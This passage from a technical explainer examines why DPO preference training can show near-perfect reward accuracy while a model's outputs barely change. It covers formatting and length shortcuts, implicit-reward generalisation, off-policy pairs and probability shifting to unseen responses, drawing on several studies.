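Someone who couldn't read the language of the summaries could therefore label nine in ten pairs correctly. The formula also holds without the independence assumption. The rule labels a pair correctly when only the chosen response has the feature and incorrectly when only the rejected one has it, and the difference between the shares of these two kinds of pairs is always $p_c - p_r$.

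The proposition covers one feature at a time, but a model can combine many. Suppose 25 independent features each appear in 60% of the larger model's responses and 40% of the smaller model's. Using any one feature to identify the larger model's response works only 60% of the time, but choosing the response with more of the 25 features works over 90% of the time.

### More data and more generators

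Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because it only gives the model more examples of the same shortcut. The gap $p_c - p_r$ depends on the two models, so the bold-text rule is right 90% of the time whether the team collects two thousand pairs or two million. More data usually does help with noisy labels, because occasional mistakes average out.

A check on the whole dataset can also miss a shortcut. Suppose the larger model uses numbered lists in 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its coding answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. If the dataset has equal numbers of maths and coding prompts, each model uses lists in half of its answers, so the feature's overall accuracy is 50%. But within maths, treating a list as a sign of the larger model is 80% accurate, and within coding, the opposite rule is 80% accurate. A language model can easily tell a maths prompt from a coding prompt,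 so it can learn a different rule for each.

Drawing the responses from a pool of models can weaken the shortcut, because the gap then varies from pair to pair. Write $\Delta_i$ for the gap between the two models behind pair $i$. Curci and colleagues show that the accuracy over the whole dataset becomes

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}_i(\Delta_i)\,\big|$$

provided that the labels depend only on quality. If a model that uses bold 90% of the time supplies the chosen response in half of the pairs, and a model that uses it 10% of the time does so in the other half, the gaps of +0.8 and −0.8 cancel. Bold text then predicts nothing. The same generators have to appear on both sides of the label for this to work, and they have to do so within each domain.

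Pooling also leaves some shortcuts in place. If better models tend to write longer answers, length will predict the label however many models the team uses. A judge may also be biased. Geng and colleagues relabelled one of their datasets with GPT-4o, and the model trained on those labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the model trained on labels based on model size. They suspect that GPT-4o favoured long responses.

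### Higher accuracy, worse models

To test the effect in training, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a public preference dataset that used many models and a judge. They replaced the responses with those of a single pair of models, labelled by model size, and trained on 1,000 batches of 128 pairs with the length-normalised loss.

Averaged over models, generator pairs and learning rates, reward accuracy was about 27% higher with the single pairs than with the judged data, but the judged data gave better benchmark results. Six models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters all improved on average with the judged data. With pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, three of the six improved and three got worse.

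The original dataset's prompts were meant for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model. Curci and colleagues therefore trained that model too, to check whether a mismatch between prompts and model had caused the difference. Before DPO, it averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks.

| Source of the pairs | Pairs with a longer chosen response | Change in OLMo2-1B-SFT's average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Many models and a judge | 55.25% | +4.80 |
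| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 81.66% | +0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81.49% | +0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 86.96% | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 47.72% | −0.88 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 43.84% | −0.44 |
| Average of the five single pairs | | −0.14 |

Length is an obvious shortcut in the Qwen and Gemma pairs. But it can't be the whole story, because the OLMo pairs have almost no length difference and did no better. (The length-normalised loss should also reduce its influence.)

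Curci and colleagues therefore tested whether a simple classifier could tell chosen answers from rejected ones by their formatting. They used answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from one of the OLMo pairs and from another pair picked as an extreme case. They described each answer by eleven features, such as bold text, bullet points, boxed results and the number of LaTeX symbols, but excluded length. The classifier reached an AUROC of 83% on the OLMo pair and 100% on the extreme pair. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random chosen answer higher than a random rejected one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

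### Did the shortcuts cause the poor results?

The classifier shows that a shortcut was available, but not that DPO used it. The 27% difference in accuracy suggests that it may have, but a difference in response quality could also explain the result. A 4-billion-parameter model may beat a 0.6-billion-parameter one more clearly and more often than a judge's first choice beats its second, which would make the pairs easier to separate by quality too. Curci and colleagues assume that the difference in quality is the same in both datasets, but the datasets share only their prompts.

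To settle the matter, one could strip the formatting from all the responses, or balance it between the chosen and rejected ones, and see whether the trained models improve. Curci and colleagues did not do this. They argue that in a large and varied dataset, the relevant features differ between domains and nobody could list them in advance.

They instead ran an indirect test with more generators and still no judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always labelled the response from the higher tier as chosen, so responses from the middle tier were chosen in some pairs and rejected in others.

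| Model trained | Average single pair | Nine generators, no judge | Many models and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Three of the four models did better with nine generators than with the average single pair, though still much worse than with the judged data. Most of the gain came from IFEval, which tests whether responses follow explicit instructions, and Qwen1.5-4B-Chat lost about 3 points on GSM8K. The nine-generator dataset also used different models and a different labelling rule, so diversity wasn't the only change. A closer comparison pooled only the models from the earlier single-pair experiments. Its differences from the average single pair were smaller, between −0.04 and +0.39 points.

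High learning rates on single-pair data severely reduced performance, so Curci and colleagues extended their search to lower ones. Some of the flat results may therefore come from models that training hardly changed, which is the first explanation. The study provides good evidence that single pairs contain strong shortcuts, but weaker evidence that these shortcuts account for the whole difference in benchmark scores.

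### Why implicit rewards lean on particular tokens

Shortcuts of this sort matter more if DPO is quick to take them. Razin and colleagues argue that it is, because its reward is a sum of token log-probabilities. They asked how one gradient step on a preference pair changes the implicit reward of some other response $\bar y$. To keep the algebra manageable, they assumed that training changes only the model's last layer, which turns the internal representation $h$ of the text so far into next-token probabilities. Leaving the prompts out of the notation, the chosen response then contributes an amount proportional to

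$$\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{k,l}\, \big\langle h(\bar y_{<k}),\, h(y^+_{<l}) \big\rangle$$

and the rejected response contributes a sum of the same form with a minus sign. The inner product in angle brackets is large when the two contexts are similar. The coefficient in front of it depends on the tokens themselves:

$$\rho_{k,l} = \mathbb{1}(\bar y_k = y^+_l) - \pi(\bar y_k \mid y^+_{<l}) - \pi(y^+_l \mid \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid \bar y_{<k})\, \pi(v \mid y^+_{<l})$$

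The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. Suppose a chosen summary contains "revenue rose", and in both contexts the model gives "rose" a probability of 0.5, "grew" 0.4 and a third word 0.1. If another summary also has "rose", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, so its reward goes up at that position. If it has "grew" instead, the coefficient is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. Its reward then goes down at that position because the two words compete for the same probability, even though they mean the same thing here.

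A separate reward model doesn't have this problem. It computes its score from the representation of the whole response, so a training step that raises one response's score also raises the scores of others with similar representations, even if their wording differs. In a simplified case with one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward fits the training pairs perfectly and still ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance.

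They then tested the idea on full-length responses, training all the parameters. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Four hand-written chosen responses expressed agreement, and four rejected ones expressed disagreement. In other experiments, they trained on UltraFeedback, then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. They also trained on RewardMATH, a set of maths solutions. The table gives preference accuracy, averaged over several language models.

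| Training data | Test data | Implicit reward | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement prompts | New prompts, original responses | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement prompts | New prompts, paraphrased responses | 0.019 | 1 |
| UltraFeedback | Its own test set | 0.646 | 0.752 |
| UltraFeedback | The test set, paraphrased or translated | 0.602 | 0.665 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 0.720 | 0.621 |
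| RewardMATH | Its own test set | 0.972 | 0.971 |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 0.515 | 0.988 |

The 0.019 is far below chance. Training taught the model to favour four particular ways of agreeing, but it also led the model to rank other ways of agreeing below other ways of disagreeing, as the negative coefficient would suggest. The RewardMATH rows are closest to what a team might see in practice, with 97% accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source and roughly chance accuracy on maths pairs from elsewhere.

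The UltraFeedback results are less dramatic. Paraphrase and translation lowered the implicit reward's accuracy by about 4 points and the separate reward model's by about 9, so the drop doesn't show that the implicit reward is more fragile. Razin and colleagues point to its lower accuracy on the ordinary test set, where new responses already express similar content in different words. The implicit reward also did better on maths and code, but they don't explain why. All these tests measure how well the model ranks texts, not what it writes, but they make it easier to see how the model in the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment could rank new pairs almost perfectly and never produce a valid route.

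### A run with 99.5% accuracy and broken output

In January 2024, the Hugging Face developer BramVanroy (2024) described a run that many readers took as an example of this. The chosen responses came from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from a weaker model. Reward accuracy reached 0.995, and the loss fell to 0.021 on the training pairs and 0.013 on the validation pairs. But the model's output often turned into endless strings of slashes and asterisks after one or two tokens.

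The outputs here got worse instead of staying the same, and the shift was certainly large enough to change them. A pair with a loss of 0.013 has a margin of about 4.3, which is a relative shift of more than 400 nats at the run's beta of 0.01.

Several people who replied suspected that the two sources were too easy to tell apart, perhaps from the first few words. One suggested cutting each GPT-4 answer at a random point and letting the weaker model finish it, so that both responses would share an opening. BramVanroy instead tried a lower learning rate, only one of the two datasets and a shorter maximum length. These changes seemed to work at first, but the symbols came back on some prompts. Nobody in the discussion established the cause. Such a shortcut would explain the high accuracy, but the slashes and asterisks suggest that probability had also moved to text outside the pairs, which the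 fourth explanation covers.

### The case for single pairs

Geng and colleagues report that a model can learn a lot from preference pairs labelled by the size of the model that wrote each response. Their delta learning hypothesis holds that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is better than what it already writes. If models usually learned shortcuts instead of the intended lesson, labelling by size should teach them very little.

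In their simplest experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with DPO on pairs whose chosen response had three bold section headings and whose rejected response had two. The model averaged 5.9 headings per response before training and 81.1 afterwards, when it turned nearly every word into a heading. Training with the labels reversed instead lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings on each side left it at 6.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the three-heading responses lowered it to 4.4.

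This is strong evidence that a difference between supplied texts can carry over to what the model writes. A difference of one heading, repeated across the dataset, was enough to dominate the output. If the clean summaries from the team with the company reports happen to have one more heading than the flawed ones, DPO may likewise teach the model to add headings.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether such pairs improve general quality. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet been through preference training, on about 265,000 pairs of responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as judge, gave an average of 63.0. In a smaller test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model from the same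 family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered it from 63.9 to 63.2.

One of their checks bears on whether the model used authorship as a shortcut. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, it agreed with the size labels 80.5% of the time, so authorship predicted about four in five of the new labels, whereas it had predicted all of the size labels. If relying on authorship had been hurting the model, the new labels should have raised its average score. The average was 62.9, slightly lower than with the size labels.

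Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a list of weights and its accuracy depends on how closely those weights point in the correct direction. Training moves the student along the difference between the stronger and the weaker teacher. Part of that difference points in the correct direction, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest comes from the teachers' errors, which do the most harm when they align with the student's errors, and this rarely happens in a space with many dimensions. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

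The proof allows for errors that recur in every pair because each teacher's weights are fixed, but only if training stops before the student learns too many of them. Curci and colleagues found that single-pair data did damage at higher learning rates, which is consistent with this condition.

The two groups used different generators, trained different models and ran different evaluations, so it is hard to say why their benchmark results differed so much. The length shortcut also differed. In the Qwen 2.5 pairs, the chosen responses were shorter on average (709 tokens against 777), which Geng and colleagues attribute to small models sometimes repeating themselves until they reach the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the limit, and in their Qwen3 pairs the chosen response was usually longer. A single pair of generators can evidently work well, but labeling responses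 by model size doesn't guarantee it.

Geng and colleagues found that Tülu-3-8B-SFT got worse when trained on pairs that preferred responses from Qwen 2.5 72B to those from the 32B or 14B model. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, in which training on pairs from two search-trained models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the question-answering benchmark MuSiQue by 1.3 points. The suggested reason is that the two models had trained on tasks of different difficulty, so they differed in more than skill.

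### What models learn from correct and incorrect answers

All of these experiments measure general ability. A team that builds its pairs around one error needs to know whether the model learns about that particular error. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Decomposing the Delta*. They took solutions to 3,500 maths problems from a single model, Nemotron-4B, so the preferred solution could not be identified by which model wrote it. They trained Nemotron-8B on four kinds of pairs, listed here with the preferred solution first: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct.

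All four improved the model's maths score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Correct over incorrect did best, but scored only 1.1 points higher than the worst. Even pairs with the wrong answer labelled as chosen produced a gain.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned mainly from the quality of the reasoning and less from the correctness of the answer. In another experiment, a judge model rated solutions from a stronger and a weaker model on five aspects of reasoning. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in one aspect worked about as well as training on all 16,500. The most consistently useful aspect was whether each step followed from the one before.

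But the result with reversed labels is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Correct solutions presumably tend to be better reasoned, so training the model to prefer incorrect ones should have done some harm. Part of the gain may come from DPO training on such solutions in general, regardless of which ones are labeled as preferred. Under either explanation, the property that Lee and colleagues used to sort the pairs had only a small effect on what the model learned from them.

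The company reports team could avoid most shortcuts by making each rejected summary a copy of the clean one with a single figure changed. Bold text, headings and length would then be the same in both summaries, so by Proposition 1 none of them would predict the label. The changed figures might still predict it, for example if they were round numbers more often than the originals.

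## Third explanation: the pairs are not text the model would write

Changing one figure in a clean summary removes most shortcuts. But if a strong model or a human analyst wrote that summary, both versions have an opening and an order of facts that the model in training might never use. The model then learns which figure belongs in a sentence it might never write.

The third explanation is that the outputs stay the same because the pairs contain text the model would be unlikely to write. DPO scores each token of a response given its prefix, the response text before that token, but when the model generates, it continues prefixes it wrote itself. Training can therefore change probabilities a lot after prefixes the model seldom writes, producing large margins and near-perfect accuracy while barely changing the probabilities the model samples from. If this explanation is right, the problem should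 occur mainly with off-policy pairs, whose responses come from somewhere other than the model being trained, rather than on-policy pairs, whose responses the model wrote itself.

### The right figure after the wrong opening

Suppose the model opens nearly all its summaries with "The company reported revenue of" and only one in a thousand with "Net sales came to". The analyst who wrote the clean summaries always opens with "Net sales came to". Before training, the model gives the wrong figure a probability of 95% after either opening, as in the earlier revenue example. Training on the edited pairs raises the log-odds of the correct figure by 6.1 nats after "Net sales came to", so the probability of the wrong figure falls to 5% and the pair counts as accurate.

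The target error rate depends on how much of that shift carries over to the model's usual opening.

| Share of the 6.1-nat shift that carries over | Wrong figure after the usual opening | Target error rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 94.9% |
| a quarter | 83% | 83% |
| half | 52% | 52% |
| all | 5% | 5% |

If what the model learns doesn't carry over to summaries with other openings, training improves only one summary in a thousand. Training also doesn't directly make the analyst's opening more common, because the chosen and rejected summaries share it and its tokens cancel out of the margin. If the rejected summary had the model's usual opening instead, DPO would make "Net sales came to" more likely, but a gain of 3 nats would raise its probability only from one in a thousand to about 2%.

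Some carry-over is likely because the network uses the same weights after both openings. In Razin and colleagues' formula, one response affects another more strongly when the contexts have similar internal representations. The explanation therefore requires the contexts to differ enough, and not only in wording, that most of what the model learns in one stays there.

The idea is older than DPO. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) traces it to imitation learning, where a system that copies an expert has no guidance once a mistake puts it in a situation the expert never encountered. DAgger, a method from 2011, addresses this by training on the situations the learner itself gets into. Language models face the same mismatch, known as exposure bias, when they train on supplied text and then have to continue their own. Researchers proposed several remedies in 2015 and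 2016. But the paper also describes the risk that a teacher model's guidance becomes unreliable on text written entirely by the student.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, argues that the model's text comes to look nothing like the fixed pairs during training, so the loss is "optimizing on an irrelevant distribution". Such drift can't explain a run whose outputs have hardly changed, so in that case the mismatch must have existed from the start. The tutorial's remedy, online DPO, would address both drift and an initial mismatch. At every step it samples several responses from the current model, scores them with a reward model, pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring and applies the DPO loss.

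### What a low loss leaves open

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the argument a mathematical form. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, its probabilities for all the responses in the dataset can be multiplied by one common factor, and the remaining probability spread over other responses in any way, without changing the loss. This is because a common factor doesn't change the difference between two log-ratios. The responses in a dataset usually have a negligible share of the total probability, so the loss leaves practically everything the model writes unconstrained. The RLHF objective doesn't, because it averages over the policy's own responses.

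Kim and colleagues go further in their Theorem 1 and conclude that a gradient step leaves the probability of any response outside the data unchanged. If this were literally true, DPO could hardly ever change a model's output, because a model almost never samples a training response word for word. The theorem leaves out the effect that training on one response has on others, which they observed themselves. After one step on a single pair, unrelated responses hardly changed in probability, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely.

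Other theoretical results don't guarantee that DPO improves the policy either. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that no theorem connects a given fall in the DPO loss to a rise in expected reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs an example with three possible responses and unlimited preference data. In this example, DPO moves the policy in the right direction, the wrong direction or perhaps not at all, depending on how often each pair of responses occurs in the data.

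On-policy pairs have a much closer connection to the outputs, at least at the first step. Write $e_\theta(x)$ for the target error rate on prompt $x$. Suppose the team samples summaries from its own model and marks the clean ones as chosen and those with an invented figure as rejected. At step 0 every pair has the same weight, beta/2, so the average update is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta,\ \text{clean}} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta,\ \text{error}} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big) = \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla \log \frac{1 - e_\theta(x)}{e_\theta(x)}$$

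where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The two sides are equal because averaging $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the model's own samples of one kind gives the gradient of the log of that kind's total probability. The first DPO step therefore directly raises the odds of a clean summary. With summaries from another writer, the averages run over somebody else's distribution and the equality fails, so any effect on the error rate has to come through carry-over. Even with on-policy pairs the equality is exact only at the start, because the stored samples go out of date as the model changes.

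*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, claims a more drastic failure, in which the implicit reward goes to infinity and the gradient vanishes if the reference model gives a chosen response almost no probability. But at step 0 the policy and the reference model are identical, so the ratio of their probabilities is 1 however small both are, and the pair has its full weight.

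### The same loss on fixed and on fresh pairs

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the source of the responses matters when the loss stays the same. They used four public preference datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side chatbot comparisons. Most of their experiments used the IPO loss, and they expected DPO to behave similarly.

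They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the original labels, relabelled the pairs with it and treated its preferences as the truth. They then trained 770-million-parameter policies in two ways. The offline runs applied the loss to the relabelled pairs. The online runs sampled two responses at a time from the current policy and used a smaller preference model to pick the winner. This smaller model also had 770 million parameters and was trained on the relabelled pairs, so both methods used the same preference data. Both also started from the same fine-tuned model.

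The golden model also judged the results by comparing each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline policy trained online with the golden model's labels. The online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline ones at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The online policies used one fixed set of hyperparameters, whereas the offline results came from a search over learning rates, betas and training lengths.

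Tang and colleagues also tested how accurately each policy classified the dataset pairs. They subtracted the starting model's log-ratio, so their measure is the same as reward accuracy. The offline policies' accuracy rose from chance to between 60% and 70%. The online policies' accuracy stayed just under 50%, although they wrote better responses. Each estimate used 256 pairs, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points, too small to explain the gap.

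An online policy never trains on the old pairs, so it won't necessarily classify them well. Tang and colleagues add that as soon as the policy gets slightly better at telling its current samples apart, it begins to produce different ones. This makes it hard for the policy to become a good classifier of any fixed dataset, even as it shifts probability towards better responses.

Comparing online with offline policies can't show whether higher accuracy helps or harms, since only one of the methods is designed to raise accuracy on those pairs. The offline policies alone are more informative, and among them accuracy had little correlation with win rate. This may be partly because win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the starting model, while accuracy climbed over training. That pattern can produce a weak correlation even if the early gains in accuracy did go with better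 writing. The plotted policies also came from a single run of each method with default settings.

These accuracies are far below the 95% or more that the team with the company reports saw, and the offline runs did improve the model's responses, though less than the online runs did. The study is therefore evidence that preference accuracy and generation quality need not go together, but it is not an example of near-perfect accuracy with unchanged outputs.

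### The same pairs in a different order

The online runs might have done better because they trained on more varied or better text. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair that an online run generated, along with its label. Training offline on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since each update is the same. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline again.

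The shuffled dataset had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run, but the offline policies did little better with it than with the original dataset. They came close to the online result only on the chatbot comparisons. Shuffling destroys the match between each pair and the model at the moment it trains on that pair. A little shuffling did no harm, and performance fell only as the shuffling increased, so the responses apparently don't have to come from the very latest version of the model.

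Better text did not close the gap either. The final online policy, which had a very high win rate, wrote both responses in each pair, and the golden model labelled them. The offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point. The responses were good but far from what the starting model would write.

To find out which property of the data helped, Tang and colleagues compared datasets with different sources for the two responses.

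| Source of the two responses | Close to the starting model? | Large difference in quality? | Offline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | both | not by design | good |
| Starting model and online policy after 800 steps | one | yes | good |
| Online policy after 800 and after 4,000 steps | neither | yes | poor |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, twice | neither | no | poor |

The original dataset counts as close to the starting model because that model had already trained on both responses of every pair. Having at least one response from near the starting model seems to have mattered most, while a larger contrast between the responses did not help by itself. These results fit the third explanation well. They also suggest that fine-tuning on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues did in the original DPO recipe, helps.

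The effect depends partly on the loss. With a loss that only raises the probability of each winning response, shuffled data did about as well as fresh sampling. The gap between shuffled and fresh data also narrowed with larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters on two of three datasets, but offline training on the original pairs caught up much more slowly.

### Judging the model's own samples

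If off-policy pairs teach a distinction that doesn't carry over to the model's own text, the implicit reward should rank that text poorly. Tang and colleagues sampled pairs from their trained policies and checked whether the implicit reward preferred the same response as the golden model. None of the policies did significantly better than chance. In theory, a perfectly optimised policy would classify every such pair correctly if the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model.

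The online policies also failed this test, even though they were trained on their own samples. So a policy can learn to write better responses without its implicit reward ranking them reliably. Chance-level accuracy on the model's own samples therefore doesn't prove that its outputs have stayed the same.

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate reward model on a small number of trusted labels, uses it to label many fresh samples from the policy, and applies the DPO loss to those samples. It collects new trusted labels during training because the reward model needs them to judge the policy's latest responses accurately. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues also tried using the policy itself to label samples, and concluded that a separate model may still be useful.

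Before testing the full method, they compared ordinary DPO on 50,000 pairs with the DPO loss applied to fresh samples. A reward model trained on an initial set of 50,000 pairs labelled those samples. All four tasks had reward functions that a program could compute. Higher values are better in every row.

| Task | DPO on fixed pairs | DPO loss on fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Use many different nouns | 12 | 33.2 |
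| Use as many of 30 given words as possible | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Write text that a larger model finds more likely than a smaller one does | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Work out an expression step by step (reward is minus the edit distance) | −17.1 | −3.5 |

Fresh samples did better on every task, by a wide margin on two of them. The tasks are artificial and the models are small, with 125 million parameters, or 1.3 billion for the mathematics. But the tasks resemble the company reports problem in one useful respect, since the reward directly measures a specific property of sampled text without relying on a general judge.

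### Is the source or the quality of the text decisive?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) complicate this explanation in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, arguing that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. They used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into quality levels, then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for the models trained on UltraFeedback prompts.

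| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | | 12.7% |
| best | worst | 36.5% |
| best | low | 34.5% |
| best | medium | 34.2% |
| best | high | 33.6% |
| high | worst | 30.9% |
| medium | worst | 26.7% |
| low | worst | 25.8% |

Varying the quality of the rejected response changed the win rate by about 3 points when the best response was chosen, while varying the quality of the chosen response changed it by almost 11 when the worst response was rejected. The table is also evidence against the strongest version of the third explanation, because training on these pairs, which Pan and colleagues treat as off-policy, nearly tripled the win rate. Off-policy pairs can evidently change a model's outputs a great deal, so a team can't blame its unchanged error rate on its pairs merely because another model wrote them.

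Pan and colleagues then replaced some of the rejected responses with samples from the model itself. With high-quality chosen responses, a 10% share of on-policy data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share raised it to 39.2%. With low-quality chosen responses, the same shares raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7% and 27.4%. They conclude that exposure bias may not be essential. That seems to understate their result, because the gain of almost 5 points is larger than the most they gained by widening the quality gap with the chosen responses fixed (2.9 points, from 33.6% to 36.5% in the table above). But accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 58.6% to 56.7% with the 10% share.

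They also consider DPO with chosen responses from a strong model and rejected responses sampled from the team's own current model. They prove that, for small beta, this nearly reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. This follows from the identity used above for the error rate. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so the effects of pushing down unsorted samples from the model cancel out on average. In their experiment, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6% on UltraFeedback, and plain fine-tuning reached 35.8%. For the company reports team, the rejected summaries therefore need to be samples that contain an invented figure. If the model makes the error in 30% of its summaries, 70% of unsorted samples would be clean, and labelling them as rejected would teach the model nothing about the error.

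Kim and colleagues changed the chosen responses instead. Starting from UltraFeedback, they sampled new responses from the same Tülu model and used the one with the highest reward as the chosen response. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons with a model trained on the original pairs. After a second round, with samples from the improved model, it won 58.6%. The new responses were both closer to the model's own text and better according to the reward model, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The second-round model had also had more training.

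Picking the best sample doesn't always help, either. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the source of the responses as a setting to tune because its effect varies so much. In several cases, DPO did better on random pairs of the model's own samples than on pairs whose chosen response was the best one available.

### When the model's own pairs made no difference

*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (Rao and Rachuri, 2026) reports a case where on-policy pairs didn't help at all. The paper studies Janus-Pro, a model that answers questions about images and also generates images from text. Janus-Pro generates each image as a sequence of 576 tokens from a fixed set of 16,384 visual codes, so DPO applies to images the same way it applies to text.

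They built 288 pairs with a real photograph as the chosen image and one generated by Janus-Pro as the rejected image. If the difference between photographs and the model's own output caused the problem, pairs made only of the model's images should have worked better. To test this, they also generated two images for each of 200 captions, at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2, and marked the one that matched the caption better as chosen. Discarding close calls left 153 pairs. They measured the results with CLIPScore, a measure of how well an image fits its caption.

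| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | CLIPScore | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.87 | |
| 288 pairs, photograph over generated image | 26.74 | −0.13 |
| 153 pairs, both images from the model | 26.71 | −0.16 |

Neither change is distinguishable from zero, given standard errors of roughly 0.15 to 0.26. Using the model's own images made no visible difference, whereas the third explanation would predict an improvement if the source of the pairs were the main obstacle.

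But the model had barely trained. For the pairs with photographs, the final loss was 0.691, close to the starting value of 0.693. If every pair had that loss, the margin would be about 0.004, which corresponds to a total shift of about 0.04 nats over 576 tokens. Rao and Rachuri report no pair accuracy. It could have been high even with such small margins, but the loss on individual pairs fluctuated around its starting value until the end of training, so many margins were presumably negative. The model failed to learn the preference, so this is not a case of high accuracy with unchanged outputs.

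They attribute the failure to how the model represents images. They argue that the quality of an image depends on all 576 tokens together, whereas DPO adds up one log-probability per token, and good and bad images look alike at that level. The flat loss they cite is weak evidence that the model can't tell the two apart, because a loss of 0.693 means only that the policy has not shifted towards either image relative to the reference model. A better clue is that the gradients from successive image pairs had almost nothing in common (an average cosine similarity of 0.006, compared with 0.040 for text answers), so the model could hardly apply what it learned from one pair to the next.

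This problem is less likely with text, where a correct figure and an invented one can differ by a single token. Janus-Pro learned from text pairs with the same learning rate and number of steps. Rao and Rachuri trained it on 1,300 pairs of answers to questions about images, and the loss fell to 0.219. The average score of its sampled answers, on a scale from 0 to 6, rose from 2.49 to 2.75, though longer answers accounted for 42% of the gain. Janus-Pro had written both answers in every pair. The study did not include a matching set of text pairs from another model, which would have tested the third explanation directly.

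## Fourth explanation: probability moves to responses outside the pairs

Even when the model writes both responses in a pair, they are only two of the many it could produce. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response, and often that of the chosen one too. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so other responses gain the probability that these two lose. Under this explanation, the responses that gain probability contain the same error as the rejected one.

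This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the chosen response loses $a$ nats of log-probability and the rejected one loses $b$, the margin is $\beta(b-a)$, which is positive whenever $b > a$. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that reducing the rejected response's probability to zero is enough to minimize the loss, whatever probability the chosen response keeps.

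Suppose the company-reports model had only four possible responses to a prompt. The table gives their probabilities before training and after each of three possible training outcomes.

| Text | Before | Reworded error gains | Unrelated text gains | Chosen summary gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean summary (chosen) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Summary with a wrong figure (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
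| The same wrong figure in other words | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Unrelated text | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Target error rate** | 70% | 75% | 33% | 40% |

In the first result, the chosen summary loses 0.05 in probability, the rejected one loses 0.37, and the reworded error gains all 0.42. The log-ratios are ln(0.15/0.20) = −0.29 and ln(0.03/0.40) = −2.59, so the relative shift is 2.30 nats. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.23, the loss is 0.585 and accuracy is 100%. But the model invents figures slightly more often than before.

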